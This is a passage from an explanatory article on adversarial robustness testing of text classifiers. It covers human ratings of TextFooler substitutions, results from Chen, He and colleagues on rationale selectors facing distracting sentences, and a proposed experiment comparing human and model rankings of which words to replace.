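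Automatic similarity measures are a poor replacement for human ratings. Tonni and colleagues compared the ratings with 11 automatic measures of how similar an altered sentence is to the original, and every correlation was between −0.14 and 0.02. A model they trained on the ratings did better, with a correlation of 0.52 on new sentences. They then made TextFooler avoid changes that this model scored as suspicious. In 18 of 23 pairs, most raters thought the new version looked more human than TextFooler's usual one. The sample was small and limited to sentences on which TextFooler had done badly, but the result shows that human judgement can improve a test even if people don't choose the words to replace.

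### Do classifiers that read only a rationale resist distraction?

Besides replacing words, a tester can add an irrelevant sentence to a text, such as a remark about tea in a beer review. A person would ignore the remark, and a selector might be able to as well, because it classifies a text only from the rationale it picks out.

*Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2022) tested this on five tasks. It added a distracting sentence to the beginning or end of the text and compared selectors with a BERT model that reads the whole text. The table shows scores before and after the addition for BERT and one selector, with and without training on human rationales. The scores are accuracy, except for SQuAD, where the model has to find an answer in a passage and is scored by F1.

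| Task | Reads the whole text | Selector | Selector trained on human rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 90.7 → 77.9 | 87.8 → 82.6 | 90.2 → 81.4 |
| MultiRC | 70.7 → 63.0 | 65.4 → 63.6 | 68.7 → 63.7 |
| SQuAD | 87.2 → 59.1 | 77.1 → 56.5 | 86.5 → 56.5 |
| Beer reviews, appearance | 93.8 → 59.5 | 93.8 → 88.0 | not tested |
| Hotel reviews, cleanliness | 99.5 → 79.3 | 94.0 → 59.3 | not tested |

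Chen and colleagues conclude that selectors are generally more robust on four of the five tasks, because their scores fell less. But a selector that starts with a lower score has fewer points to lose. After the distraction, this selector scored clearly higher than the ordinary model on beer reviews, moderately higher on FEVER, about the same on MultiRC and slightly lower on SQuAD.

It did much worse on hotel reviews, where the task was to judge cleanliness. When the added sentence described a car as "clean" or "dirty", the selector included that adjective in its rationale 98.5% of the time, compared with half the time for "old" or "new". It had apparently learned to select words about cleanliness regardless of what they described.

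Training on human rationales did not make the selector more resistant to an added distracting sentence. Its scores rose on text without the sentence, but stayed almost the same or fell slightly on text with it. On MultiRC, the training raised the selector's agreement with people from an F1 of 15.8 to 36.1 out of 100, but also raised how often it picked the distracting sentence, from 36% to 59%. The distracting sentences resembled the relevant evidence that human rationales train a model to pick.

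Training the model to ignore irrelevant text worked better. Chen and colleagues added random Wikipedia sentences to the training texts and penalised the model for selecting them. On FEVER, the score on texts with a distracting sentence rose from 81.4 to 86.1 for the selector trained on human rationales, and from 82.6 to 87.0 for the one trained without them.

### A clean test of human word choice

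To test whether people can replace the model's ranking of words, researchers would have to separate the choice of word from the choice of substitute. They could take a research classifier and texts that it labels correctly. Before anyone picked words, they would list the replaceable words in each text and prepare the same number of substitutes for each word. People not otherwise involved would check that the substitutes kept the meaning and sounded natural.

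Each of the following would then rank the replaceable words:

- People who see only the text and its label. One group marks the words that justify the label, and another guesses which words the classifier used.
- A second classifier. One version differs from the target only in its random seed, and another has a different architecture.
- A random order, repeated many times.
- The target classifier's own importance scores.

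The researchers would take the top one, two and three words from each ranking and try every combination of the prepared substitutes. With five substitutes per word, three words give only 215 altered versions, so the result would not depend on how well the researchers searched. New judges who didn't know where a version came from would check that the combined changes still left a fair example. Every ranking would be tested with the same number of changes, so a poor ranking could not match a better one just because more of the text was altered.

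For a given number of changed words $k$, let $s_k$ be the share of texts for which at least one valid change alters the label. The result for people, or for a second classifier, could be expressed as

$$\text{share of the benefit recovered} = \frac{s_k - s_k^{\text{random}}}{s_k^{\text{own}} - s_k^{\text{random}}}$$

Suppose that changing two words alters 10% of labels when the words are chosen at random, 22% when people choose them, 31% when they are chosen by the second classifier's ranking, and 40% when they are chosen by the target's own ranking. People's choices would then recover 40% of the target ranking's gain over random choice (12 of 30 percentage points), and the second classifier's ranking would recover 70% (21 of 30). This share can exceed 100%, because a ranking based on removing words is not always the best guide to replacing them. If the target's own ranking hardly beat random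 choice, the share would be unstable and there would be little gain to recover.

The researchers should also report how many queries and how much of people's time each ranking takes. A list of sentiment words would be a useful extra comparison, since it needs neither. If people did no better than the list, a tester could use the list instead.
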